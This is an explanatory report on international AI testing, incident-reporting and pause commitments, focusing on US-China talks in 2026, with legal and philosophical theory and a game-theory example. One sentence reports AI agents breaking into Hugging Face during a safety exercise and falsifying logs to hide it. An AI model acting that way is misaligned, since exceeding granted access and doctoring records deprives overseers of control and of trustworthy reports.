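# International commitments on AI testing, disclosure and pausing between states with rival values

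## What is a process-based commitment, and which ones exist for advanced AI?

Since 2024, governments and companies have made international promises to test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models before release, to report serious incidents and, in at least one text, to stop work that they cannot make safe. Few of these promises are legally binding. The United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models, have joined very few of them together, and an agreement that left out either country would miss a large part of the technology. The two governments also openly want different things from AI. Nuclear arms control is a partial precedent, because Washington and Moscow agreed on detailed rules for counting and inspecting missiles while they were rivals and neither accepted the other's political system. Whether states can do the same with AI depends first on the kind of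 promise they make.

### Procedures and results

A process-based commitment is a promise to follow a procedure, whatever goals the party pursues with the technology. Suppose a state promises that every AI developer on its territory will test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and send the results to a named agency before release. The state keeps this promise if the developers run the tests and the results arrive in time, even if a model later proves dangerous in a way the tests missed.

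An outcome-based commitment is a promise to bring about or avoid a stated result. For example, a state might promise that no model from its territory will ever give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. If a model did, the state would have broken its promise even if the model had been carefully tested. A treaty could also set a maximum level of risk, or a share of the economic benefits for poorer countries.

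Parties that commit to a procedure can specify in advance what would count as a breach, such as a missing test or a late report. If they commit to an outcome, a failure may come to light only after the harm, and they may then argue for years over its cause. However, a party can fully comply with a bad procedure without making anyone safer.

International lawyers draw a similar distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice treated the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation of conduct. A state must use all means reasonably available to it, but it does not breach the duty merely because genocide happens anyway. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, requires each party to destroy its chemical weapons by a deadline, and a party that misses the deadline has failed to comply, however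 hard it tried.

Process-based commitments only partly match obligations of conduct. The Court treats an obligation of conduct as a duty of diligence, and judges decide afterwards whether the state tried hard enough. A promise to run a named test by a named date is much more exact. It is closer to an older version of the distinction, which Roberto Ago drafted in the 1970s for the UN's International Law Commission. Ago separated duties that prescribe a specific course of action from duties that set a goal and leave the means to the state. The Commission dropped his scheme from its final articles on state responsibility in 2001. Any such scheme has the problem that many duties fit both classes, since delivering a report is an action and also a small result. For AI, the useful distinction is between results that a party controls by itself, such as delivering a report to an agency, and results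 in the world that depend on much else.

Four technical terms recur in nearly all of these texts. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, so the models that qualify change every few months. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. Lawmakers like to use it as a measure because engineers can count it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For instance, testers might place a model in a sealed network and see whether it can break into the other machines. A threshold is a stated level of capability, compute or risk at which a duty begins. Compute thresholds are only loosely related to danger. Risk thresholds are more closely related to it but harder to measure.

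### Treaties, political commitments and pledges

A promise's legal force is separate from what it covers. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, and obliges the parties to perform it in good faith. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong, and the injured party may have lawful remedies even if there is no court with jurisdiction and no police force.

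A political commitment is a promise between governments that they do not intend to be legally binding. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Cold War blocs made promises on borders and human rights, is the standard example. A government that breaks such a promise may lose trust, and its partner may stop cooperating, but the partner has no legal claim. Governments can make or drop these commitments quickly and without parliamentary approval.

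Company pledges are promises made by firms, and no state is a party to them, though governments often invite the pledges and host the events where firms announce them. A legislature can later write a pledge into law, and in some countries a regulator may treat breaking a public promise as deceiving customers. Unless one of these happens, a firm can change its pledge whenever it likes.

Legal force and strictness need not go together. A treaty can contain vague duties, and a pledge can contain a severe one.

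### What the rivals disagree about

Washington and Beijing disagree about domestic and international political order. China is a one-party state whose diplomats want AI rules to come through the United Nations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the UN the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke of "globally applicable rules and standards" that serve common prosperity and common security. By contrast, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said in May 2026 that Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then take them to the world, according to The Daily Signal's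 *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. President Donald Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

They also disagree about state control of information. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold core socialist values and forbid output that incites the overthrow of the state. The First Amendment would stop the American government from imposing most such rules on private developers, so an answer about the Communist Party that a Chinese regulator would record as a safety failure would be lawful speech in the United States. However, a presidential order of July 2025 requires "ideological neutrality" in the models that federal agencies buy.

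Another question is who should lead. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said in November (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Bessent had said in May that he did not think the two countries would be holding talks if China were ahead. At a conference in Shanghai in July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). Chinese commentators attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear of losing the race.

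Trump and Xi Jinping describe the danger of AI differently. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* contrasted Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said that the technology must develop under human control. At the November summit Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed watching. The American government does see danger in some models, however. Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for cyberattacks, so part of the disagreement is about which country's systems are the hazard.

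The last dispute is about speed, and much of it concerns which country should slow down. Trump told Fox News that he would accept "reasonable" rules, though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Wang spoke of developing AI and governing it together, but did not propose a slower pace. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, which slows only China.

### Ends and facts

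Some of these disputes concern what a party ultimately wants from AI, whether national primacy, a certain political order, prosperity or survival. Others concern facts, such as how likely a model is to escape its operators' control. One way to sort them is to ask whether the two governments would still disagree if they believed the same things about the world.

Good evaluations could, in principle, settle a dispute between Washington and Beijing about the danger of AI, for example by convincing both that the next generation of models had a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe. But no evaluation could settle whether a chatbot should be free to criticise the Communist Party. The dispute over leadership is even harder to resolve, because two countries cannot both be first. Even if they held identical beliefs about the danger, each might prefer that the other stop sooner.

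How fast a government wants to develop advanced AI depends on what it hopes to gain and what it thinks could go wrong. New evidence would therefore change its view, but would not necessarily lead the two governments to agree.

Real statements often mix claims about facts with claims about ends. Bessent's case for American leadership is partly factual, since he holds that frontier laboratories are the best defence against attacks with Chinese models. If a lead turned out to give no such protection, that reason would no longer hold, but the wish to be first might well remain. Public claims about facts are also poor evidence of belief, because a government that is ahead has a motive to call the danger small, and one that is behind has a motive to call for common controls. Shared tests may therefore narrow the factual disputes, but if states wait for their ends to converge, they may never reach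 an agreement.

### The United States and China, September to November 2026

The two governments took their first joint steps of 2026 on AI through their trade negotiators, who met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry then announced that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would set up an AI dialogue under the existing trade mechanism and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior sponsors with direct access to both presidents. It also makes the same officials responsible for AI safety and tariffs, so a dispute over one could disrupt talks on the other.

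Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the United States and China had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due "by November 2026". They had also agreed on "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026). Such a channel is a standing line on which one government warns another of a serious AI event. The Chinese State Council published an almost identical passage the next day, but it put the next exchange "in" November and used "AI" instead of "SI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two passages side by side.

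The American passage doesn't mention the first session or the trade mechanism, both of which the Chinese commerce ministry described. The fact sheet records an agreement between the leaders to say "super intelligence", which the Chinese passage doesn't include. Neither passage contains a duty to test, limit or pause anything, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would call for the channel. The September text therefore amounts to two process-based political commitments, one to talk and one to build a telephone line.

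Testing was first mentioned publicly on 10 November, when Bessent addressed the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. He added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. Exchanging practices is a real but small step, because governments can tell each other how they might test a model without promising to test any particular one, let alone share the results.

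Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers in other countries, which had let them rent computing power they could not buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Treasury was thus preparing both cooperation on testing and a new limit on China's compute in the same month.

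Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" to reporters at the White House.

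The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control, according to a Xinhua report relayed by Global Times (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, noted that China's foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems either. VOA found no written statement from after the talks that included the military understanding. The public evidence for it therefore comes only from the American side, mainly from a television interview. The Chinese readout promised an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. Bessent's remarks about the military understanding did not mention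 the plan.

If the understanding holds, it is a purely process-based commitment, because it requires a person in the decision chain but leaves open what that person decides, or for which cause. It is also very loose. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. A precedent is the November 2024 agreement between President Joe Biden and Xi that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations without defining any of them.

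The September agreement promised another session of the dialogue by the end of November. The Korea Times took this to mean the Shenzhen summit, and the Global Times and VOA accounts of Shenzhen describe talks between the presidents but no separate session. A fourth Trump–Xi meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) lists the tariff cuts and the tariff truce as the expected business there, and no decision on AI.

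### The other instruments

Outside the bilateral talks, the most demanding written commitment to stop developing or deploying AI is a company pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed it at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Zhipu AI of Beijing, and the British and South Korean governments published it. Each company promised to assess its frontier models for severe risks, set thresholds for when those risks would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep the risks below them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risks below the thresholds.

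That clause mixes the two kinds of commitment. Setting thresholds and publishing a plan are procedures, while keeping risk below a stated level is an outcome. The promise to stop depends on the company's own judgment of that risk. Because the company also chooses the threshold, it could honour the text while taking risks that others would refuse.

The European Union's AI Act imposes the firmest duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate such a model, including with simulated attacks, and must also reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, including American and Chinese firms, without their governments' consent.

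The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the only treaty among these commitments. It requires its parties to assess and manage the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. The United States signed it in 2024, under Biden. China did not take part in the negotiations.

In August 2025, UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 created a scientific panel of forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence and may not prescribe policy. It can help rival states only with the factual part of their disagreement.

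On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called on companies to test models before release and to give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their statement also calls on governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It asks UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Norway, Spain, Australia and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, although Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Most of the text says what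 others should do, so it is closer to a negotiating position than to a commitment.

One week later Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers the companies' internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (Associated Press, September 2026).

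| Instrument | Parties | Procedure covered | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sixteen companies at launch, from North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf | Risk assessment, thresholds, published safety plans, a promise to stop in the extreme case | Company pledge | In operation since May 2024; more companies joined later |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | EU member states; covers every provider on the EU market | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Binding EU law, with fines | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission's enforcement powers date from August 2026 |
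| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States | Risk and impact assessment; review of the need for bans | Treaty, binding on states that ratify | Open for signature since September 2024; needs five ratifications to take effect |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members, through the General Assembly | Yearly scientific summary; yearly meeting of governments | Resolution without binding duties on states | Created August 2025; the resolution set the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 |
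| Statement on control of frontier AI | 21 countries and the European Commission | Calls for tests before release, shared incident reports and a possible new body | Political statement | Published 22 September 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Trump; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Voluntary, not enforceable | Signed 29 September 2026 |

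The Seoul pledge is the only one in the table that both American and Chinese developers have joined, and it creates no obligations between their governments. Among the binding instruments, the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence and lets each party exempt its national security activities. On military use, the United States and China have only their 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons and whatever Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen.

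## Why would rivals with different ends accept the same procedures?

Two governments can accept the same rule for different reasons, without approving of each other's. Washington might want developers to test every frontier model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks because it fears Chinese hackers, and Beijing might want the same test because it fears American ones. Legal and political theorists have studied such agreements for decades, mostly among citizens of one country. They explain fairly well how people with opposed views find terms they can all accept, but it is harder to explain why a rival would keep following those terms.

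### Agreement without shared reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for an agreement on a rule or decision among people who disagree about the reasons for it. He began with judges, who hold different moral and political views and have to decide many cases quickly. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) argued that they cope by agreeing on who wins the case and on a narrow reason for it, without trying to settle the larger questions.

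People can also agree on ordinary laws without agreeing on the reasons for them. Some support protecting endangered species because they feel a duty towards nature, others because they want stable ecosystems or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Drivers can accept a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, and agree that a particular driver broke it, without a theory of criminal punishment.

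People who disagree about an abstraction can look for agreement on specifics, or "move to a level of greater particularity", as Sunstein (1995) put it in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. Diplomats often do the reverse, beginning with shared principles and hoping to fill in the details later. On Sunstein's account, American and Chinese officials who could not agree on what makes a model safe should try to agree on a single test, including which network the model must try to break into and how many hours it gets.

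People can also agree on a principle and disagree about how it applies to hard cases. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but they disagree about abortion. American legislators have often created agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving other officials to decide what that meant. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) considers such abstract agreements crucial to making a constitution, and agreements on particular practices crucial to living under one.

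Rival states have no agency or court that could decide for them what an abstract principle requires. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit relies on such a principle. If a system picks its own targets while an officer watches on a screen and can stop it, one government could say that a human takes part in the decision, and the other could deny it.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is good evidence that people with different philosophies can write a text together, but much weaker evidence that rival powers will accept binding duties. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's discussions of human rights at the time, recalled that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why. However, the Soviet Union and its allies abstained from the vote,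 and the Declaration was not legally binding.

Judges, unlike governments, also have to decide the dispute before them, and the losing side normally obeys because it accepts the court's authority. Two governments can leave a question open for decades, and either can abandon an agreement after making it. Sunstein's theory can therefore help states find terms, but it doesn't explain why they would keep them.

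### What holds an agreement together

The philosopher John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), described two ways an agreement between people of different beliefs can hold. One is a modus vivendi, which each side keeps only because it benefits under the current balance of power. Rawls's example is a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Prudent negotiators write the terms so that neither state gains by breaking them and both know this. Each state remains ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change.

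In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions or philosophies each support the same principles for their own moral reasons. It looks like a truce between evenly matched rivals until power shifts. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy, so they tolerated each other only while neither could win. If they had shared an overlapping consensus on toleration, the side that became stronger would have kept tolerating the other.

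Any AI agreement between the United States and China would start as a modus vivendi, because each government would sign for what it gained and keep watching the balance of power. Rawls thought such arrangements could become deeper commitments. People who accept a constitution reluctantly may come to value it after years of seeing it work, but only if the other side has behaved well during that time.

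In *Law, Morality, and the Relations of States* (1983), the political theorist Terry Nardin asked what could unite states that have no common goal. He contrasted associations built on a shared purpose, such as military alliances, with associations built only on common rules about how each member may pursue its own purposes. Diplomacy is an association of the second kind. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations commends its rules to nations "irrespective of their differing constitutional and social systems", and the American and Soviet embassies stayed open throughout the Cold War. In Washington in September, Xi similarly said that China and the United States have "different histories and cultures, social systems and development paths", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), which also reported that he and Trump had agreed to base relations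 on respect, fairness and reciprocity.

A duty to test AI models only partly fits Nardin's account. Diplomatic immunity is useful to any state that wants embassies, whatever else it believes. But a government would accept a testing duty mainly to prevent a disaster, and if it stopped believing in the danger, it would see little point in the duty. So the parties need at least one shared purpose, even if it is only to avoid a catastrophe that would hurt both.

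Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin built their theory of arms control on a minimal common purpose. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), they defined it as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less violent if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. They thought Washington and Moscow could remain hostile and still share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wanted, such as one that began with a false alarm. They also did not equate arms control with disarmament. Two sides might be safer with more missiles if these were well protected, because neither side would then have to fire first for fear of losing them. Schelling and Halperin also counted informal understandings as arms control, along with restraint that one side shows on its own in the hope that the other will respond.

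AI gives rivals another common interest. In 1961, each superpower mainly feared a decision by the other's government, but an AI developer's systems can also harm its own country. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that in 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the American platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the break-in. A state therefore gains from testing its own models even if its rival tests nothing, though the gain may not outweigh what it loses by going slower.

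### From research communities to states

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. Some researchers worked on present harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, others worked on the possible dangers of far more capable systems, and the two camps risked competing for policymakers' attention. Stix and Maas proposed that the camps support the same policies where they could, while keeping their different reasons. Both might back measures against AI-generated disinformation, for example, because a society that cannot tell what is true would struggle to deal with any danger.

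Stix and Maas recommended agreeing on procedures without agreeing on ends when the underlying dispute is unlikely to be settled soon and a practical problem cannot wait. The American and Chinese disputes over political order and leadership will certainly not end soon. The urgency is less certain, since a government that thinks the danger is small or remote sees no need to hurry. Stix and Maas conceded that their proposal assumes an urgency others could contest.

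Stix and Maas describe a historical case involving rival states. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of American scientists came to oppose defences against ballistic missiles. They agreed on concrete policy goals, persuaded officials, and kept up links with Soviet scientists. Stix and Maas credit this work with preparing the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Experts on both sides discussed a common understanding of the danger years before their governments agreed to limit these defences.

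But the proposal was easier for researchers to agree on than a similar commitment would be for states. Both camps wanted responsible AI policy, and they were addressing governments that could turn a joint proposal into law. No authority can impose law on the United States and China in that way. A researcher would also gain very little by quietly dropping a joint position, while a state might gain a lead over its rival by secretly skipping an agreed test.

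States can borrow Stix and Maas's way of choosing policies. Much of the researchers' disagreement was about facts and forecasts, so Stix and Maas looked for measures worth taking under either forecast. An official who regards loss of control over AI as science fiction may still want to know whether a new model can shut down a power grid, because criminals could use it for that. A test of the model's hacking skill would be as useful to him as to a colleague who fears the model itself.

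Stix and Maas also named three weaknesses, all of which would be worse between states. An agreement that skips the underlying dispute can break suddenly, because the parties haven't worked out its limits. Two governments that promised to test models "before release", for example, might discover too late that they disagreed about models a company uses only inside its own laboratories. An early deal can also cut short a discussion that would have led to a better one. Finally, the parties may agree only on a vague principle. Stix and Maas contrasted a statement that developers should ensure responsible development with a certification scheme that names safety tests somebody can carry out. They called the vague version a "worst-of-both-worlds" result, because it discourages open argument about principles without producing any policy.

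### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how rivals could gain from the same procedure and what would tempt them to break it.

Two states, A and B, each decide whether their developers will test new models thoroughly or skip the tests. Leading in AI is worth 10 to a state, parity is worth 5, and trailing is worth 0. If only one state skips the tests, it saves time and takes the lead. A catastrophe would be worth −100 to each state, whoever caused it. Its probability is 10% if both skip testing, 6% if one does, and 2% if both test.

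A state's payoff is the value of its position minus the expected loss from a catastrophe. If both states test, each gets 5 − 2 = 3. If both skip testing, each gets 5 − 10 = −5. If only one tests, it gets 0 − 6 = −6 and the other gets 10 − 6 = 4. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | −6, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, −6 | −5, −5 |

Each state does better by skipping, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't skip, and −5 instead of −6 if the other does. Without an agreement, both skip and get −5, although both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs do not depend on why a state wants to lead. A may hope to spread democracy and B to protect one-party rule, but each would still gain 8 from an agreement that both kept.

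Now suppose B catches A cheating with probability *d* and responds by skipping its own tests before A has gained a lead. A then gets −5 if caught and 4 if not, so cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) − 5*d* = 4 − 9*d* on average, while honest testing is worth 3. A therefore keeps its promise if *d* is greater than 1/9, or about 11%, so even fairly poor inspections would be enough.

If A believes that the risks are a tenth as large, at 1%, 0.6% and 0.2%, it values joint testing at 4.8, joint skipping at 4 and skipping alone at 9.4. Cheating is then worth 9.4 − 5.4*d*, where *d* is the chance that B catches it, so A tests honestly only if *d* is above about 0.85.

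If only A is this sceptical, B must watch A very closely, while A can watch B loosely. Yet A gains only 0.8 from the agreement, so it has less reason than B to let inspectors in. If the tests reduce each side's payoff by 1 through expense and delay, A would get 3.8 with the agreement and 4 without it, so it would refuse to sign, even though B would still gain 7.

Rivals can therefore bridge opposed ends more easily than opposed estimates of risk. However, how much a state values the lead still matters, whatever it wants the lead for. A state that accepted the original risks but valued leading at 55 instead of 10 would also need a *d* of 0.85 to stay honest. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" implies a very high value for the lead.

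The length of the tests matters as well. If they were quick enough, skipping them might raise a state's position only from 5 to 8, and testing alone might lower it only from 5 to 2. Each state would then do better by testing, whether its rival tested (3 rather than 2) or not (−4 rather than −5), and inspections would be unnecessary. The example also assumes that B notices the cheating in time to respond, which is a stronger assumption for a long pause than for a single test.

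The two governments have not been close to agreeing on how dangerous AI is. At first, each dismissed warnings of an existential danger from AI as a plot to benefit the other, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Trump spoke of a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, and Chinese leaders and media accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of "fearmongering" on America's behalf. The rhetoric has since cooled. But a government that suspects its rival's warnings will not revise its estimate of the danger because of them. It is more likely to trust tests that its own experts have run on its own country's models.

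### One dialogue under two names

The official texts of September 2026 are a small example of how Washington and Beijing can agree on a procedure while disagreeing about what to call its subject. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted the White House's list of results from Xi's visit. The Chinese passage on AI is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

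| Clause | American text | Chinese text, official English version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
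| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The Chinese-language original, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), omits the word "bilateral" from the clause on incidents and calls the November meeting a "dialogue" instead of an exchange. Neither difference from the English version affects what the governments have to do.

Clauses this similar probably came from one negotiated draft, with each government using its own word for the technology. The two lists do not always match so well. In the American version, the leaders agreed that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon". In the Chinese version, they agreed on the weaker demand that Iran honour its existing commitment not to develop one. The AI clauses match about as closely as those in which the United States welcomes two giant pandas to Atlanta. That is a reason for caution,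 because governments easily agree on wording that requires little of them, such as a promise to hold a meeting or set up a telephone line.

The two governments agreed on the dialogue and the channel even though they disagreed on what to call AI and on whether they had settled on a name. Trump dislikes "artificial" because it makes the intelligence sound "fake", The Korea Times reported, and he wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

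In 1972, the United States and China agreed on principles for their relations despite their opposing views. The Shanghai Communiqué stated each side's views on Taiwan, Vietnam and Korea in separate passages and noted the "essential differences" between their social systems. On Taiwan, the United States acknowledged China's position without endorsing it. That formula helped the two governments deal with each other for half a century, though they still argue about what it means.

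The name of the AI dialogue could cause similar trouble later. At present the two clauses on incidents cover the same systems. But if American officials start using "super intelligence" only for the most capable models, China might expect a warning about a smaller model when Washington thinks it has no duty to give one. The governments could avoid this by defining an incident by what happened, so that they wouldn't have to agree on what to call the system involved. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

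### Objections

Some critics deny that a procedure can be neutral between rivals. Sunstein discussed a version of this view, on which interpreting rules always involves contested moral and political claims. For AI, somebody has to choose which dangers to test for, who writes the tests and what counts as failure, and each choice involves values. Procedures can also affect the leading country and its rival differently in the race. A rule that delays every release costs the leading country's companies more sales, while a pause can keep the other country behind, so a government may praise a rule as neutral when the rule favours it.

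Rivals can accept a rule that isn't neutral if each prefers it to having no rule, by a large enough margin that cheating isn't worthwhile. In 1972 the United States agreed to freeze its land-based missile launchers at 1,054 and the Soviet Union at about 1,600. Washington accepted the unequal limits partly because it was ahead in other weapons. Congress approved the deal but asked the president to seek equal limits next time. A biased rule can survive if the parties bargain over the bias, although the side it disadvantages will try to reopen it.

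Negotiators can also limit what a rule decides. Sunstein suggested relying on rules that give people entitlements and leave the outcomes to them. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement in which each government arranges the tests on its own territory, decides under its own law whether a model may be released, and has to give the other only proof that the agreed tests took place. Beijing could still ban a chatbot for its politics while Washington allowed it. This works less well for a pause, which itself determines the outcome by stopping work and keeping the country that is ahead at that moment in the lead.

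Rawls's account of the modus vivendi raises a different worry, that an agreement each side keeps only because of the current balance of power is in danger whenever that balance shifts. In AI, it can shift within months. A state that expects to pull far ahead will want to leave, and one that expects to fall far behind may cheat while cheating could still help. A weaker state might even sign to gain time, then leave once it has caught up.

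The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty gives some support to both sides of this argument. The United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been, much as Rawls would have expected. By then the treaty had limited missile defences for thirty years, including a decade after the Soviet collapse. An AI agreement that lasted only three years could still cover several generations of models. Procedures differ in how much they depend on the balance of power. Triolo thought that an incident channel could stay useful when tension was high if the governments protected the sensitive information that passed through it. A pause would be much more fragile, since a state would be giving up its own progress while it lasted.

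Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the rivalry leaves room for much beyond talk. He said at a panel discussion, reported by VOA, that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. In the worked example's terms, both states value the lead highly and think they can have it, which is when cheating is most tempting.

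Events so far have mostly supported McGuire's view. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. In November, Bessent offered to exchange testing practices, which remains only an offer, and within a week the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to compute. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). At the summit, neither government announced a duty to test models.

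Yet McGuire also said dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and could build confidence. That matters a great deal if the main obstacle is that they estimate the risks differently. In the worked example, if talks persuaded the sceptical state that the risks were half as large as its rival believed, instead of a tenth, the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating would fall from 85% to about 43%. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit", and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more.

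The Cold War suggests that rivals can quickly find more to agree on, but usually after a fright. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought Washington and Moscow close to nuclear war. They agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and on a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. Their first limits on missiles took almost nine more years. AI companies now release new models every few months, so limits that took as long would come far too late for the models that worry negotiators today.

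## How would a testing commitment work, and whose values do the tests contain?

Two governments that promise to test AI models have to agree on which models to test, when to test them, which hazards to test for, who runs the tests, who sees the results, and what a developer must do after a bad result. Most of the practical experience comes from two offices, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both rely largely on developers to grant access voluntarily, and neither can order a company to hold a model back.

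### What the promise has to specify

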